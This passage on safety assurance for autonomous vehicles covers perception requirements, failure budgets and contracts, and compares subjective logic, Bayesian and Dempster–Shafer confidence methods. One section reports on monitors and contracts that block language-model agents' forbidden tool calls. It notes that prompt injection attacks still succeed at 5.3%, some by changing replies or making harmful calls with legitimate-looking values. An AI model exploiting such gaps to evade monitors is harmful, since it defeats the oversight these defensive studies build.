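3. Perception's output is in that set exactly when s is in wp(perception)(wp(controller)(S)). For the whole loop, the requirement is therefore S ⊆ wp(perception)(wp(controller)(S)).

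Rueß and Burton give the second formula correctly but swap the two sides of the third. A car that crashes from every state would satisfy their version, because its weakest precondition is the empty set, which is a subset of S. They also reverse the condition for replacing the controller.

If perception's output is only a description of the road, the second formula would pass a camera network that always reports an empty road, because it is safe to keep driving on an empty road. The outcome depends on the real road as well as the description, so the output in the formula has to be a pair, the real state and the description. wp(controller)(S) then has to contain the pairs for which the controller's action is safe.

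Perception contracts account for the real road. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes such a contract as a looser substitute for the perception module. It allows every output the module produces in some part of its environment, and the control loop must stay safe when the contract replaces the module.

### How far the car must see

Suppose the car is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s. It takes 0.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². With speed v, delay t and deceleration a, the stopping distance is

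vt + v²/(2a) = 6.9 m + 13.8 m ≈ 20.7 m.

If the camera network overestimates distances by up to 2 metres, a pedestrian who is 20.7 metres away may seem to be 22.7 metres away. The controller must therefore brake for anyone who seems to be within 22.7 metres, and the network must report a pedestrian at no more than 22.7 metres by the time she is 20.7 metres away.

When the estimate is exact, the extra 2 metres make the car brake earlier than necessary, sometimes for people who would have stepped out of the way.

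The required range also depends heavily on speed and grip. Here it is for two speeds and two rates of braking, including the 2-metre margin:

| Speed | Dry road (7 m/s²) | Wet road (5 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 22.7 m | 28.2 m |
| 80 km/h | 48.4 m | 62.5 m |

A network that locates pedestrians correctly from 50 metres, as in the AMLAS example, is barely good enough for 80 km/h on a dry road and not good enough in the rain, which the top claim of the braking case also covers.

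### From faults to accident rates

No camera network meets such a requirement every time. Rueß and Burton call perception faulty when it violates its requirement, and they call it a failure when the whole loop acts unsafely. If perception is the only possible cause of failure, then

P(Failure) = P(Failure | Faulty) × P(Faulty).

Suppose the car has one urgent encounter with a pedestrian every 10,000 hours, and perception violates its requirement in one such encounter in 1,000. Only one violation in 20 makes the car brake too late, because the car is usually going more slowly than the speed assumed in the requirement. The probability of braking too late is 0.05 × 0.001 = 5 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter, or 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. This is ten times the limit of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ for missed or late braking.

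The result depends heavily on the assumption that faulty perception is the only cause of failure. The full formula has a second term, P(Failure | not Faulty) × P(not Faulty), for failures that occur even though perception met its requirement. If the brakes fail in one urgent encounter in 100,000, this term alone adds 10⁻⁹ per hour, twice the limit.

Engineers therefore have to divide the limit among the components. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method for systems with learned parts. A team of experts examines the data flows between components, using guide words such as "too late" and "wrong value" to identify possible deviations, and notes the causes and consequences of each. The team links these into chains of events and combines the chains into fault trees. It then tries different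 failure rates for the components until it finds a practical combination that meets the system's target.

For the braking system, the engineers could allow 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour for perception and 10⁻¹⁰ each for the controller and the brakes. With the figures above, perception may violate its requirement in at most 6 × 10⁻⁵ of urgent encounters, or about one in 17,000. Adding the limits is safe even if the faults are related. Dividing a target between two sensors that back each other up is harder, because both may fail at once.

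This claim is testable, unlike the one about 10⁹ hours. If perception meets its requirement in 50,000 independent, randomly chosen urgent encounters, the engineers can be about 95% confident that it is within the limit. But they would have to stage or simulate nearly all of these encounters, and argue that the staged and simulated ones resemble real ones. They would also need evidence that urgent encounters are as rare as they assumed, and that only one violation in 20 leads to late braking.

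Dong and colleagues tried their method on a simulated underwater robot that inspects pipelines and cables. They wanted to base its safety target on the performance of human divers and remote operators but lacked the data. They estimated the probability that the learned component misclassifies a random input, weighted by how often each kind of input occurs in use. They left claims about locating objects, detecting them in time and tracking them to future work. The braking requirement depends mainly on location and timing, so it would need separate measures.

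ScenicProver combines proof and testing to check such requirements. In the example, the car has a radar, a laser sensor and a camera system, and uses the median of their three distance estimates. The radar's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if there is no rain or snow. When both conditions hold, at least two of the three estimates are accurate, so the median is accurate even if the camera's estimate is wrong. The engineers can prove this case and use their whole testing budget on the other cases. Vin and colleagues report that this gives stronger guarantees than testing the whole system with the same computing budget, although the proof depends on the manufacturers' specifications being correct.

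### Turning contracts into argument fragments

A contract contains much of what a safety argument needs. In *Deriving Safety Contracts to Support Architecture Design of Safety Critical Systems*, Sljivo, Jaradat and colleagues attach evidence to each contract. They distinguish strong contracts, which must hold wherever the component is used, from weak ones, which hold only in certain settings.

One of their weak contracts covers the wheel brakes of an aircraft. It guarantees a response within 10 milliseconds, provided that the hydraulics take at most 4 milliseconds, the control unit 4, communication 0.1 and the emergency mode 1, for a total of 9.1. The contract also assumes a particular processor platform and compiler. A timing analysis under these conditions supports the guarantee.

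A similar contract for the car's reaction time, with invented figures, would translate into an argument like this:

| In the contract | In the safety argument |
|---|---|
| Guarantee: the car reacts within 0.5 s | Claim |
| Assumption: the camera network takes at most 0.3 s | Subclaim, supported by the network's own contract |
| Assumption: the controller takes at most 0.05 s | Subclaim, supported by the controller's contract |
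| Assumption: the brakes take at most 0.15 s | Subclaim, supported by the brakes' contract |
| Assumption: the software runs on the specified chip | Subclaim that needs evidence about the finished car |
| Evidence: a timing analysis | Evidence for the claim |

Software can do this translation. *Assurance Aware Contract-based Design for Safety-Critical Systems* (Sljivo, 2018) maps the parts of a system model to the parts of a safety case and gives an algorithm that uses the model to fill in argument patterns. Engineers no longer have to copy the values into a table by hand, and when a contract changes, they can see which evidence to review again.

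Checking that contracts fit together does not show that the components meet them. If the camera network actually takes 0.4 seconds, the contracts are still consistent, but the car reacts too late. Sljivo therefore requires further evidence that the system behaves as its contracts specify.

### Where the derivation breaks down

The derivation gives the distance at which the network must report a pedestrian, but it does not define "pedestrian" precisely. It is unclear whether the word includes someone on a scooter or a child inside a cardboard box. Engineers can prove that a controller brakes whenever the reported distance is below 22.7 metres, but they can only test the network on labelled images because they have no formula for what a pedestrian looks like. Rueß and Burton observe that learned systems are most successful in exactly the tasks that are hard to specify concisely.

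Some properties of a network, such as resilience, do have a formal definition. A network is resilient if small changes to an image do not change the output. But a resilient network can still be wrong. Dong and colleagues give the example of a classifier that answers "dog" to every image, which is perfectly resilient but unreliable.

The list of assumptions is also likely to be incomplete. For example, the stopping-distance calculation relies on the unstated assumption that the road is level. On a 10% downhill slope, gravity reduces the braking from 7 to about 6 m/s², and the car needs about 23 metres to stop from 50 km/h. This uses up the entire 2-metre margin, even if every component meets its contract.

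According to *Model-Based Compositional Reasoning for Complex Systems of Systems (SoS)* (Aiello, Rodes and colleagues, 2016), this kind of analysis has two conditions. The assumptions must be comprehensive, and the components must deliver what they guarantee. Sljivo and colleagues consider contracts inevitably incomplete unless there is something to check them against, such as a fault tree. But a fault tree can also have gaps. The one in the aircraft example did not include the assumptions about the platform and compiler, so Sljivo and colleagues had to add them.

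Assumptions about perception are especially easy to leave out. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025), a study of published guarantees for systems that combine software with physical machinery, found that many analyses rely on an unstated assumption that sensing is accurate.

### Contracts for language-model agents

A general-purpose language model has no specification of a good answer from which to derive its guarantees. Researchers have instead written contracts for the model's tool calls, which are the commands it uses to act on other software. A contract might require the model to get approval before issuing a refund and limit the refund to $42.

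Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, translate such rules into a temporal logic, which can express that one action must come before another. A program checks each call before it runs and blocks those that break a contract. They tested this on 280 customer-service tasks, some of which the rules forbid:

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
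|---|---|---|
| Model without the rules | 91% | 32% |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second model checks each call | 24% | 98% |
| Contracts | 90% | 98% |

Contracts worked well on tasks with explicit rules but protected less completely against recorded prompt injection attacks, reducing their success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%. Of the attacks that still succeeded, 82% involved no harmful tool call, such as those that only changed the agent's written reply. In the rest, the agent made a harmful call with values that looked legitimate.

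*Soteria* (He, Desai et al., 2026) checks an agent's whole plan before it starts. Each tool has a precondition and a postcondition, and a theorem prover checks that every step's precondition follows from the earlier steps. Standard procedures, such as cancelling a reservation, become sub-plans with their own contracts, so the prover can check a larger plan without examining their individual steps. With sub-plans, 65 of 68 plans passed verification, compared with 38 of 60 without them.

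Across 207 tasks and four models, the agents never violated a specification, because a monitor blocked every call that would have violated one. This result depends on having the right specifications, and while checking their results, He and colleagues had to correct some rules and add others that were missing. They also assume that the tools behave as their contracts describe. Following the rules did not ensure that the agents finished their tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 90% of the retail tasks, but no model completed more than 19% of a set of long tasks with files and documents.

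*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) goes further and requires the agent to supply a proof with each tool call. A theorem guarantees that, under four assumptions, the agent complies with its contract at every moment. The condition each call must meet is also the weakest that ensures compliance, relative to the models used in the proofs, much like the weakest precondition for perception. The agent can therefore use any strategy whose calls keep the contract.

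Other contracts allow some misbehaviour. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) requires an agent to obey its hard rules throughout a session with at least a given probability. The agent may break a soft rule if it recovers within a set number of steps, again with at least that probability. A support agent could have a hard rule against revealing another customer's data and a soft rule about its tone. If two such agents work together, engineers cannot simply multiply their probabilities of success, because agents that run on the same model often fail on the same tasks.

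## Calculating confidence across a joined argument

Suppose engineers have joined the modules for the camera network, the controller and the brakes. They trust the claim about the brakes almost completely, they have some evidence about the camera network, and nobody has checked one of the assumptions. To decide how far to trust the top claim, they need rules for combining these levels of trust. Computer scientist Audun Jøsang's subjective logic is one such set of rules.

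The calculation gives a level of confidence in a claim, which is easy to mistake for a probability within the claim. Barrett and colleagues compare this to weather forecasting, where someone may be 95% confident in a stated chance of rain.

### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

An opinion about a claim divides one unit of mass into belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u. It also includes a base rate a, the probability the claim would have without any evidence. Jøsang (2013), in *Subjective Logic*, calculates an opinion from r favourable and s unfavourable observations:

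- b = r/T
- d = s/T
- u = W/T

Here T = r + s + W, where W is a prior weight that sets how quickly evidence reduces uncertainty. W is usually 2, in which case eight successful tests and no failures give the opinion (0.8, 0, 0.2), and eighty successes give (0.98, 0, 0.02).

The expected probability is E = b + a·u, so the base rate a sets how much of the uncertainty u is added to the belief b. With eight successes and a base rate of 0.5, E is 0.9. Each opinion corresponds to a Beta distribution with parameters α = r + aW and β = s + (1 − a)W, a curve over all possible success rates that narrows as evidence accumulates.

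An opinion separates ignorance from conflicting evidence. If nobody has tested the camera network, the opinion is (0, 0, 1). If it passed 500 tests and failed 500, the opinion is (0.499, 0.499, 0.002). The expected probability is 0.5 in both cases, but in the first the engineers need to run tests, while in the second they need to find out why the network fails.

The opinion does not help them find the reason. If all the passes were by day and all the failures at night, the opinion would be the same as for a coin that landed heads half the time, even though the results could be predicted from the time of day.

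Jøsang illustrates the value of separating belief from uncertainty with an example in which analysts assess whether a neighbouring country is planning an attack. Given their spies' reports of troop movements, an ordinary probability calculation gives "no aggression" the highest probability of the possible plans, 54%. In subjective logic, the belief in that plan is zero and the uncertainty is 0.77, because the 54% comes entirely from a 70% base rate for peace and not from the troop movements. Jøsang argues that a single probability hides this. A base rate from a long record of similar disputes would still be informative, however.

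Counting test results gives an opinion about the next result, but the claim in the safety case may be about something else. Suppose the camera network detects 9,985 of 10,000 pedestrians. The belief that it will detect the next one is 0.998. But if the claim is that it misses at most 0.2% of pedestrians, the Beta distribution gives that claim a probability of only about 84%. Engineers who attached the 0.998 to the claim would be far too confident in it.

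### Four operators

**Conjunction** applies when a conclusion needs all its premises. For two independent opinions, Jøsang's formulas are:

- b = b₁b₂ + [(1 − a₁)a₂b₁u₂ + a₁(1 − a₂)u₁b₂] / (1 − a₁a₂)
- d = d₁ + d₂ − d₁d₂
- u = 1 − b − d

**Disjunction** applies when one premise is enough:

- b = b₁ + b₂ − b₁b₂
- d = d₁d₂ + [a₁(1 − a₂)d₁u₂ + (1 − a₁)a₂u₁d₂] / (a₁ + a₂ − a₁a₂)
- u = 1 − b − d

**Cumulative fusion** combines separate sources of evidence about the same claim, and has the same effect as adding up their observations:

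- b = (b₁u₂ + b₂u₁) / (u₁ + u₂ − u₁u₂)
- u = u₁u₂ / (u₁ + u₂ − u₁u₂)
- d = 1 − b − u

**Deduction** passes confidence from a premise P to a conclusion C through a warrant. In ordinary probability, P(C) = P(P)·P(C | P) + P(not P)·P(C | not P). Subjective logic replaces the two conditional probabilities with opinions about C, one if P is true and one if P is false. It calculates a third opinion, for the case where nothing is known about P, from these two and the base rates. The opinion about C is then the average of the three, weighted by the belief, disbelief and uncertainty about P.

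The choice of operator matters a great deal. Here are the results for the opinions (0.9, 0, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), with base rates of 0.5:

| Operator | Use in the braking argument | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | Missed braking is rare enough, and so is braking without cause | (0.78, 0.10, 0.12) |
| Disjunction | The camera or the lidar will detect the pedestrian | (0.98, 0.00, 0.02) |
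| Cumulative fusion | Two separate tests support the same claim about the camera | (0.89, 0.05, 0.05) |

The belief in the conjunction is 0.06 higher than 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 because the base rates treat an unknown claim as having an even chance of being true. With base rates of 0, the belief would be exactly 0.72. A cautious engineer might prefer base rates of 0, because nobody has shown that an unexamined safety claim is true half the time.

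### An argument with explicit warrants

Earlier applications of subjective logic to safety cases covered only parts of an argument. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) assigns an opinion to every goal, assumption and piece of evidence in a GSN diagram, and an operator to every link. Each link has its own warrant, which consists of the two conditional opinions that deduction needs. Engineers can derive these opinions from counts or expert judgement. When engineers have little data about what happens if a premise is false, Herd and colleagues advise them to assume that the conclusion is probably false too.

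In the example, the top goal G1 needs both G2 and G3. Two separate arguments, G4 and G5, support G2. Either of two safety measures, G6 or G7, is enough for G3. Sn1 is the evidence for G4, Sn2 for G6 and Sn3 for G7, and G5 has no evidence.

Every warrant gives the conclusion an opinion of (0.95, 0, 0.05) if the premise is true and (0, 1, 0) if it is false. The second opinion is strict, since a claim can be true for reasons outside the argument. If the base rates are set so that an unknown premise leaves the conclusion unknown, each warrant turns an opinion of (b, d, u) on the premise into (0.95b, d, u + 0.05b) on the conclusion.

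The table shows the example worked by hand, with base rates of 0.5 for conjunction and disjunction. The partial evidence is (0.9, 0, 0.1) for Sn1, (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) for Sn2 and (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for Sn3.

| Goal | Calculation | Perfect evidence | Partial evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| G4 | Sn1, then warrant | (0.95, 0, 0.05) | (0.855, 0, 0.145) |
| G2 | G4 fused with G5, then warrant | (0.90, 0, 0.10) | (0.81, 0, 0.19) |
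| G6 | Sn2, then warrant | (0.95, 0, 0.05) | (0.76, 0.10, 0.14) |
| G7 | Sn3, then warrant | (0.95, 0, 0.05) | (0.57, 0.30, 0.13) |
| G3 | G6 or G7, then warrant | (0.95, 0, 0.05) | (0.85, 0.05, 0.10) |
| G1 | G2 and G3, then warrant | (0.86, 0, 0.14) | (0.73, 0.05, 0.22) |

Herd and colleagues report (0.74, 0.05, 0.21) for the top goal with partial evidence. The difference of 0.01 comes from G2, where their belief is 0.82 instead of 0.81.

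Even with perfect evidence, belief in the top goal is only about 0.86, because the path from Sn1 to G1 has three warrants, each with a belief of 0.95, and 0.95³ is about 0.86. With a path of ten such warrants, it would fall to about 0.60. If engineers split a step into two smaller ones to make it easier to check, their calculated confidence falls unless they judge each smaller step to be more reliable than the original.

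The calculation can also help engineers decide where to look for more evidence. If they found independent evidence for G5 that was as good as Sn1, belief in the top goal would rise from 0.73 to about 0.77.

### Keeping an assumption or consuming it

An assumption such as "the car has only two hazards" limits what an argument establishes. Herd and colleagues offer two ways to handle it. Engineers can keep the assumption attached, so that their opinion is about "claim G1, given assumption A1" and every claim above G1 carries the same condition. Or they can "consume" it by using deduction to combine their opinion about A1 with their opinion about G1 given A1, which gives an opinion about G1 alone. They then mark A1 as consumed so that nobody discounts for it again higher in the argument.

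If the opinion about A1 is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and G1 is certainly false whenever A1 is false, consuming A1 reduces the belief in G1 from 0.74 to roughly 0.44. The published opinion of (0.74, 0.05, 0.21) therefore applies only if there is no doubt about A1.

Herd and colleagues also try the opinion (0, 1, 0) for A1. They label this "full uncertainty", but it means that the assumption is certainly false. Full uncertainty would be (0, 0, 1). An engineer entering dozens of opinions could easily make the same mistake.

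Marking an assumption as consumed does not prevent double counting when two branches share the assumption and each consumes it separately. Suppose the claims about the camera and the lidar both assume that the test roads resemble real ones, and the engineers assign this assumption a belief of 0.9 and a disbelief of 0.1. If they consume it in each branch and then join the branches by conjunction, they multiply by 0.9 twice, which gives a factor of 0.81 instead of 0.9. They should keep the assumption attached in both branches and consume it once, where the branches meet.

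### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose two reports about the camera network each give the opinion (0.8, 0, 0.2). Cumulative fusion gives a belief of 0.32/0.36, or 0.89, and an uncertainty of 0.11. This is correct if the reports describe separate sets of eight successful tests, because there were sixteen successes in total. If both reports describe the same eight tests, the second adds no evidence, but fusion still raises the engineers' belief from 0.80 to 0.89. Ten copies of the report would raise it to 0.98.

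For evidence that overlaps completely, averaging fusion is the better choice. It averages the observations instead of adding them:

- b = (b₁u₂ + b₂u₁) / (u₁ + u₂)
- u = 2u₁u₂ / (u₁ + u₂)

Two copies of (0.8, 0, 0.2) now give (0.8, 0, 0.2). Jøsang explains the choice between adding and averaging with two sensors that monitor the same process. Engineers should add the observations if the sensors monitor it at different times, and average them if they monitor it at the same time.

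Real evidence often overlaps partly. If the two reports share four of their eight tests, there are twelve different successes, and the belief should be 12/14, or 0.86. Cumulative fusion gives 0.89 and averaging gives 0.80. Jøsang mentions a hybrid operator for such cases, but counting each test once from the test records is simpler.

*Multi-Source Fusion Operations in Subjective Logic* (2018) points out that some fusion operators have no well-defined result for three or more sources, because the order of combination matters. For example, suppose three reports have eight, eight and zero successes. Averaging the first two and then averaging the result with the third gives four, but starting with the last two gives six. The average of all three is 5.3, so engineers should use a version of the operator that takes all the sources at once.

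Herd and colleagues call two opinions independent if their sources of evidence do not overlap. They acknowledge that safety cases often lack this independence, for example when several measurements use the same data set or AI model. Their definition also seems too weak for cumulative fusion. Two sets of test images may share no images but both come from sunny afternoons in one city. Fusing the opinions based on them would lower the stated uncertainty about all driving conditions, even though the evidence covers only sunny afternoons in that city.

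Treating claims that share evidence as independent can make confidence either too low or too high. Suppose two claims depend entirely on one expert, whom the engineers expect to be right about both with probability 0.9 and wrong about both otherwise. The correct probability is 0.9 for both the conjunction and the disjunction, but assuming independence gives 0.81 for the conjunction and 0.99 for the disjunction. Engineers should therefore be most suspicious of shared evidence where an argument's strength depends on having alternatives or several sources. Whether the car's components fail together is a separate question.

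### Confidence in a contract

A contract guarantees nothing if its assumptions fail, but the car may still be safe. Herd, Zacchi and Burton (2024), in *A Deductive Approach to Safety Assurance*, include this possibility by treating a contract as a deduction from its assumptions to its guarantees. They need three opinions:

- whether the assumptions hold;
- whether the guarantees hold if the assumptions do (the sufficiency claim);
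- whether the guarantees hold even if the assumptions do not (the resilience claim).

The four possible outcomes are linked to the known and unknown scenarios of ISO 21448, with violated assumptions representing the unknown scenarios. The match is loose because engineers may know that fog violates an assumption.

Their example is a neural network that must recognise construction signs so that a car on autopilot can hand control back to the driver. It found 500 of 510 signs, which gives the opinion (0.977, 0.02, 0.004) for sufficiency. For the assumption that the camera works properly in suitable weather, they translate the judgement "very likely true with high confidence" into (0.874, 0.051, 0.075). They have no information about resilience, so the opinion for it is (0, 0, 1).

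Deduction gives (0.89, 0.018, 0.092) for the top claim, with an expected probability of 0.98. This is surprisingly high for a system that may have no protection against a broken camera. It implies a base rate of about 0.98, which in effect assumes that the system will succeed 98% of the time even when its assumptions fail. If the system succeeded half the time in those cases, the expected probability would be 0.94, and if it always failed, it would be 0.89. The uncertainty of 0.092 is a useful warning, but someone who saw only the 0.98 would miss it.

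The sufficiency claim is false as worded because it requires the network to classify every construction sign correctly, and the network missed ten. Strong belief that the network will recognise the next sign does not change this.

### Putting a number on a doubt

Engineers can also calculate how much a defeater should reduce their confidence. fortiss' *Quantitative Assessment of Assurance Cases* describes AutoFOCUS, a tool that computes belief, disbelief and uncertainty from the number of defeaters engineers have ruled out, such as 15 of 29. *Certus* (2025), a language for writing confidence calculations, treats a defeater as a premise that lowers confidence in the claim above it. Before calculating, it checks the formulas against 12 rules for handling defeaters.

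*Integrating Defeaters into Subjective Logic-Based Quantitative Assurance Arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) gives a defeater its own opinion, which changes the opinion it challenges. The paper introduces two operators for this, a sceptical challenger and a refuting challenger. The refuting challenger moves belief to disbelief and leaves uncertainty unchanged. If the shift is proportional to the belief in the defeater, a defeater with a belief of 0.25 changes an opinion (belief, disbelief, uncertainty) from (0.8, 0, 0.2) to (0.6, 0.2, 0.2).

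This suits a defeater that provides evidence against the claim, such as a video of the network missing a cyclist. A doubt about the quality of the evidence should increase uncertainty instead. Jøsang's discounting operator does this by multiplying the source's belief and disbelief by the trust in the source, and counting the rest as uncertainty. If the engineers' trust in the image labels is 0.8, a test result of (0.9, 0, 0.1) becomes (0.72, 0, 0.28). The disbelief stays at zero because bad labels do not show that the network is bad.

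The refuting challenger can also be applied while a system is in use. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) tests this on a simulated car that detects traffic cones. A monitor examines ten camera frames at a time and records a violation for each frame in which the network misses at least half of the cones in range. The update first fuses the results of the ten frames with the existing opinion, then applies the refuting challenger in proportion to the evidence of violations.

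Suppose the opinion about the network is (0.8, 0, 0.2), and one of the next ten frames is a violation. Fusion alone gives (0.85, 0.05, 0.10), so the belief would rise despite the violation. The refuting challenger then reduces the belief to about 0.78. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues count the violation twice because they want the system to react to danger at once and regain trust slowly.

The rule is meant to lower confidence after every violation, but it can fail to do so when there was little evidence to begin with. If the opinion starts at (0.5, 0, 0.5), the same ten frames raise the belief from 0.5 to about 0.72. Because of the extra penalty, the belief also no longer summarises the observations, so it is more useful as an alarm than as a measure of how often the network works.

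Consecutive frames mostly show the same cones, so ten frames contain much less information than ten separate encounters. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues assume that each group of ten is independent of the others, and plan to model the dependence in future work. Until then, driving slowly past one easy row of cones can raise the calculated confidence far more than the evidence justifies.

### Bayesian networks and Dempster–Shafer theory

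A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain statements with arrows from each statement to those that depend on it. Engineers must supply a probability for each statement with no incoming arrows. For every other statement, they must supply one for each combination of truth values of its parents, the statements with arrows leading to it. A statement with five parents therefore needs 2⁵, or 32, probabilities. The method of Herd and colleagues would need only one operator and two conditional opinions for the same step, although a Bayesian network can be simplified in a similar way when the conclusion requires all five parents to be true.

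A Bayesian network can represent shared causes directly. Suppose two tests of the camera network use labels from the same team, and the engineers start with a probability of 0.5 that the camera network is safe and 0.9 that the labels are good. With good labels, a safe network passes each test 95% of the time and an unsafe one 5% of the time. With bad labels, any network passes each test 95% of the time. The tests are otherwise independent.

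Passing one test raises the probability of safety to 0.87, and passing a second raises it to 0.91. A calculation that ignored the tests' shared labels would give 0.98. The second test adds little because the main remaining doubt is about the labels, and another test with the same labels cannot resolve it. Cumulative fusion cannot represent this dependence between the tests.

A basic Bayesian network assigns the same probability, 0.5, to a fair coin landing heads and to a claim about which nothing is known. Engineers can show how sure they are of each probability by replacing it with a distribution, but then they have even more to specify.

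Dempster–Shafer theory needs less information about each claim. Engineers divide one unit of mass among "true", "false" and "either", which gives the same three numbers as an opinion, without a base rate. These numbers give a range instead of a single probability, so (0.8, 0, 0.2) means the probability is between 0.8 and 1.

The theory's best-known operator, Dempster's rule, multiplies the masses from two independent sources, discards the combinations that contradict each other, and scales up the rest. This can reduce uncertainty much too fast. *The Cumulative Rule for Belief Fusion* gives the example of two sensors that have each observed 198 correct parts and no faulty ones, so each has an uncertainty of 0.01. Cumulative fusion halves this to about 0.005, as expected from twice the evidence. Dempster's rule reduces it to 0.0001, which would normally take almost 20,000 observations.

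The rule can also give strange results when sources disagree, as the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh showed. In a version of his example for the car, the camera gives 99% to "pedestrian" and 1% to "plastic bag", while the lidar gives 99% to "cyclist" and 1% to "plastic bag". Dempster's rule assigns 100% to "plastic bag", because it is the only answer to which both sensors give any weight. That result would follow if each sensor were completely reliable about what it ruled out, but it is absurd for two fallible sensors, and the car should brake.

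| Method | What engineers must supply | Result for each claim | Treatment of shared evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | Starting probabilities, and one for every combination of parents | One probability | Engineers add the shared cause to the diagram |
| Dempster–Shafer theory | Masses for "true", "false" and "either", and a rule for combining them | A range of probabilities | Dempster's rule assumes that there is none |
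| Subjective logic | The same masses, a base rate, an operator for each combination and two opinions for each warrant | An opinion and its Beta distribution | Engineers choose between adding and averaging |

How much input a method needs also depends on how it handles warrants. Herd and colleagues describe a Dempster–Shafer method that requires values for the link from each premise to the conclusion and for the link from all the premises together. Their own method combines the premises and then applies one warrant. This is less work, but an engineer who trusts one premise's link much more than another's has to record the difference elsewhere.

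Engineers can use different methods for different parts of a safety case. Rushby suggests Bayesian networks where several pieces of evidence support a single claim, which is where overlap between tests matters most. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) proposes a simpler probabilistic method for the argument above that point, which uses how claims break down into subclaims.

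## Where confidence calculations fail and how else a case can be judged

Most inventors of methods for calculating confidence have supported them with a single example in which the result looks reasonable. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 methods and looked for examples in which the result looks unreasonable. Five of the methods use Bayesian networks, six use Dempster–Shafer theory or related approaches such as subjective logic, and one uses weighted averages.

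They reproduced each method's published example, then changed a few details but kept the original weights and formulas, so that nobody could blame an odd result on misuse of the method. They found counterexamples to nine of the 12 methods and had no suitable example for the other three. Bloomfield and Rushby later wrote that all 12 had failed, which overstates the finding.

### Two implausible results

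In one counterexample, a Dempster–Shafer method assesses an argument about 21 hazards by averaging the ratings of the evidence for each. For each of 20 hazards, engineers rate the evidence 0.8 sufficient, 0.1 insufficient and 0.1 uncertain. The rating for the whole system is 0.80 sufficient. If the rating for one hazard then drops to 0.05 sufficient and 0.90 insufficient, the overall rating falls only to 0.77. The method still accepts the argument, although almost nothing supports the claim about that hazard.

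Graydon and Holloway then relabelled 19 of the well-supported hazards as a single hazard. The system and the evidence stayed the same, but the rating fell from 0.77 to 0.08, and the method rejected the argument. Most of this drop seems to be a slip in their arithmetic. The published figures match a calculation that leaves each of the three remaining hazards with a weight of 1/21 and counts the missing 18/21 as uncertainty. With weights of a third each, the rating would be 0.56 and the argument would still pass. That drop of 0.21 is large for a relabelling. It would disappear if the merged hazard kept the combined weight of the 19 it replaced, but the method's inventors did not explain how to choose weights.

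Another counterexample uses a Bayesian network for the claim that a system is safe because engineers have eliminated hazards A and B. Graydon and Holloway changed only the confidence that the list of hazards is complete:

| Confidence that the list is complete | Calculated confidence in safety |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 90.0% |
| 85% (original example) | 89.5% |
| 0.1% | 86.4% |

Someone who is almost certain that the hazard list is incomplete should not be 86% confident that the system is safe. The three results lie on a straight line, so the network in effect gives a system an 86.4% chance of being safe even if its list is known to be incomplete.

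### Faulty mathematics or faulty inputs

Graydon and Holloway do not claim that the underlying theories of probability are wrong. In the hazard-list example, the network calculated correctly from absurd conditional probabilities, and better probabilities would have fixed the result. Another method bases a hazard log's score partly on whether there is information about its writers' competence, so a log by two engineers with a long record of incompetence can get full marks.

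Other failures come from the choice of model. One Bayesian network has separate nodes for how often failures occur and how severe they are. It gives the same result for a system whose worst failures are the rarest and for one whose worst failures are the most common, although the second has about a million times the risk. The inputs are accurate, but the network doesn't record which severity goes with which frequency.

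Better inputs for confidence calculations are hard to find because Graydon and Holloway know of no trustworthy data on how strongly each kind of evidence supports each kind of claim. They also found that few of the methods explain how to use the result, so an engineer who calculates 80% confidence does not know whether that is enough to put a system into service.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that most of the counterexamples arise because the methods calculate confidence in logically unsound arguments. Reviewers should have rejected the claim about the badly supported hazard before anyone calculated confidence. For the hazard list, they would multiply the 90% confidence in the two hazard claims by the confidence that the list is complete. This gives much more sensible results of 76.5% for the original example and 0.09% for the pessimistic one.

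Bloomfield and Rushby's reply about relabelling hazards is weaker. Two subclaims with confidence of 95% and 50% average 72.5%. If engineers split the first into ten parts at 95% each, the average rises to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived, because ten small test campaigns would each give less confidence than one large campaign. That is true of test campaigns, but engineers who are 95% sure that they have eliminated a hazard should be at least as sure about each part of it. Weighting the subclaims is a better answer, since the average stays at 72.5% if the ten parts share the weight of the original.

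### Adding up doubts

Engineers rarely know whether their premises are independent, but they can still calculate a minimum for the conclusion. The doubt about a premise is one minus the confidence in it. If a conclusion follows from n premises with confidence p₁ to pₙ, then

confidence in the conclusion ≥ 1 − [(1 − p₁) + … + (1 − pₙ)],

or zero if the right-hand side is negative. This is the sum-of-doubts bound. It holds because the chance that at least one premise is false is at most the sum of the separate chances. The two are equal when no two premises can be false together. Barrett and colleagues describe the bound as assuming independence, but it does not.

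Here is the confidence that all the premises are true when each has a confidence of 99%:

| Number of premises | Guaranteed minimum | If independent | If all are true or false together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 90.4% | 99% |
| 50 | 50% | 60.5% | 99% |
| 100 | 0% | 36.6% | 99% |

A hundred premises, each held with 99% confidence, guarantee no confidence in the conclusion, because each could be false in a different 1% of the possible cases, so that one premise would always be false. This lower bound of zero means only that the separate confidence levels are compatible with the conclusion being false. To guarantee 95% confidence in the conclusion, engineers would need an average confidence of 99.95% across the hundred premises.

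### Soundness before numbers

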